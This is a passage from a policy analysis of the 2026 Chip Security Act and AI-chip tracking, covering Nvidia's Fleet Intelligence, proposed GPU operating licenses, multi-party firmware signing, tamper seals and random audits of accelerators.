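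The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, Faisal reports. The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 4, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

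The chip industry has sent mixed messages about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment on his account. But *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers had already demonstrated timing-based location checks on H100s, so the basic method works on existing accelerators. Those demonstrations do not show how well it would withstand an operator with extracted keys.

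On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and Martin reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The requirement covers only companies that have a business relationship with Nvidia, so it does not reach a smuggler who buys servers through a shell company and never installs the software.

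Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced GPU. The license would be verified before the chip could connect. The scheme resembles RAND's offline licensing and would affect undeclared chips more than tracking does, since a smuggled accelerator without a valid license would lose much of its value.

### Objections and possible safeguards

Critics worry that these mechanisms would create new weaknesses. Software that can report on every accelerator, or turn it off, would attract attackers. Someone who stole the signing key for licenses might be able to disable thousands of data centers or unlock smuggled chips. Even a simple location service would collect a list of sites that a hostile military would want.

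The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that chips already transmit data such as temperature and power use, so adding location takes little technical change. This argument is persuasive for timed replies, which don't require the ability to switch anything off, but it is a weak defense of operating licenses. The draft of the Chip Security Act described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* would prohibit features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. This is a useful legal limit, but engineers would still have to find the flaws. Publishing the design, as the Caliptra project does for its root of trust, lets outside researchers help.

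Owners also object to losing control of equipment they have paid for. Someone who buys an accelerator normally decides when to update it, and may have good reasons to wait. One Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the latest export rules were already creating more compliance work for honest buyers, but that he would accept Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

An accelerator that installs new firmware only if several parties have signed it could protect its owner, or a state, from changes imposed by one party. Suppose the signers are Nvidia, the US and China. If any two signatures are enough, Nvidia and the US can approve an update that China opposes, so China would probably refuse this arrangement. If all three must sign, any of them can block an urgent security fix.

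A compromise would be to require all three signatures only for the small part of the firmware that enforces the agreement, and let Nvidia update the rest on its own. This works only if the hardware prevents the rest of the firmware from interfering with the protected part. That is hard to guarantee, but reviewing a small component is much easier than reviewing every driver and firmware release.

Of the objections to these methods, evasion is the hardest to address with technology alone. An operator can disconnect a chip, move it between checks or attack the hardware directly. Tamper-evident seals reveal some of this, and an enclosure can also erase the chip's keys when somebody opens it. But an accidental knock or a faulty sensor could also erase the keys and make an expensive repair necessary, so manufacturers would need a reliable way to restore a chip after a false alarm.

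A seal is useful only if somebody examines it, but the inspector does not have to examine all 10,000 accelerators in the example. If the operator has secretly removed 100 of them, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours of work, which a few teams could finish in several days.

The operator must not know when the inspectors are coming. Rehman, who has no legal background, observes that the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. That argument is sound, because an operator with two weeks' warning could bring back the 100 missing accelerators, or borrow replacements if the inspector only counts chips. Checking each chip's key would expose the replacements, unless the operator had extracted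 the missing chips' keys.
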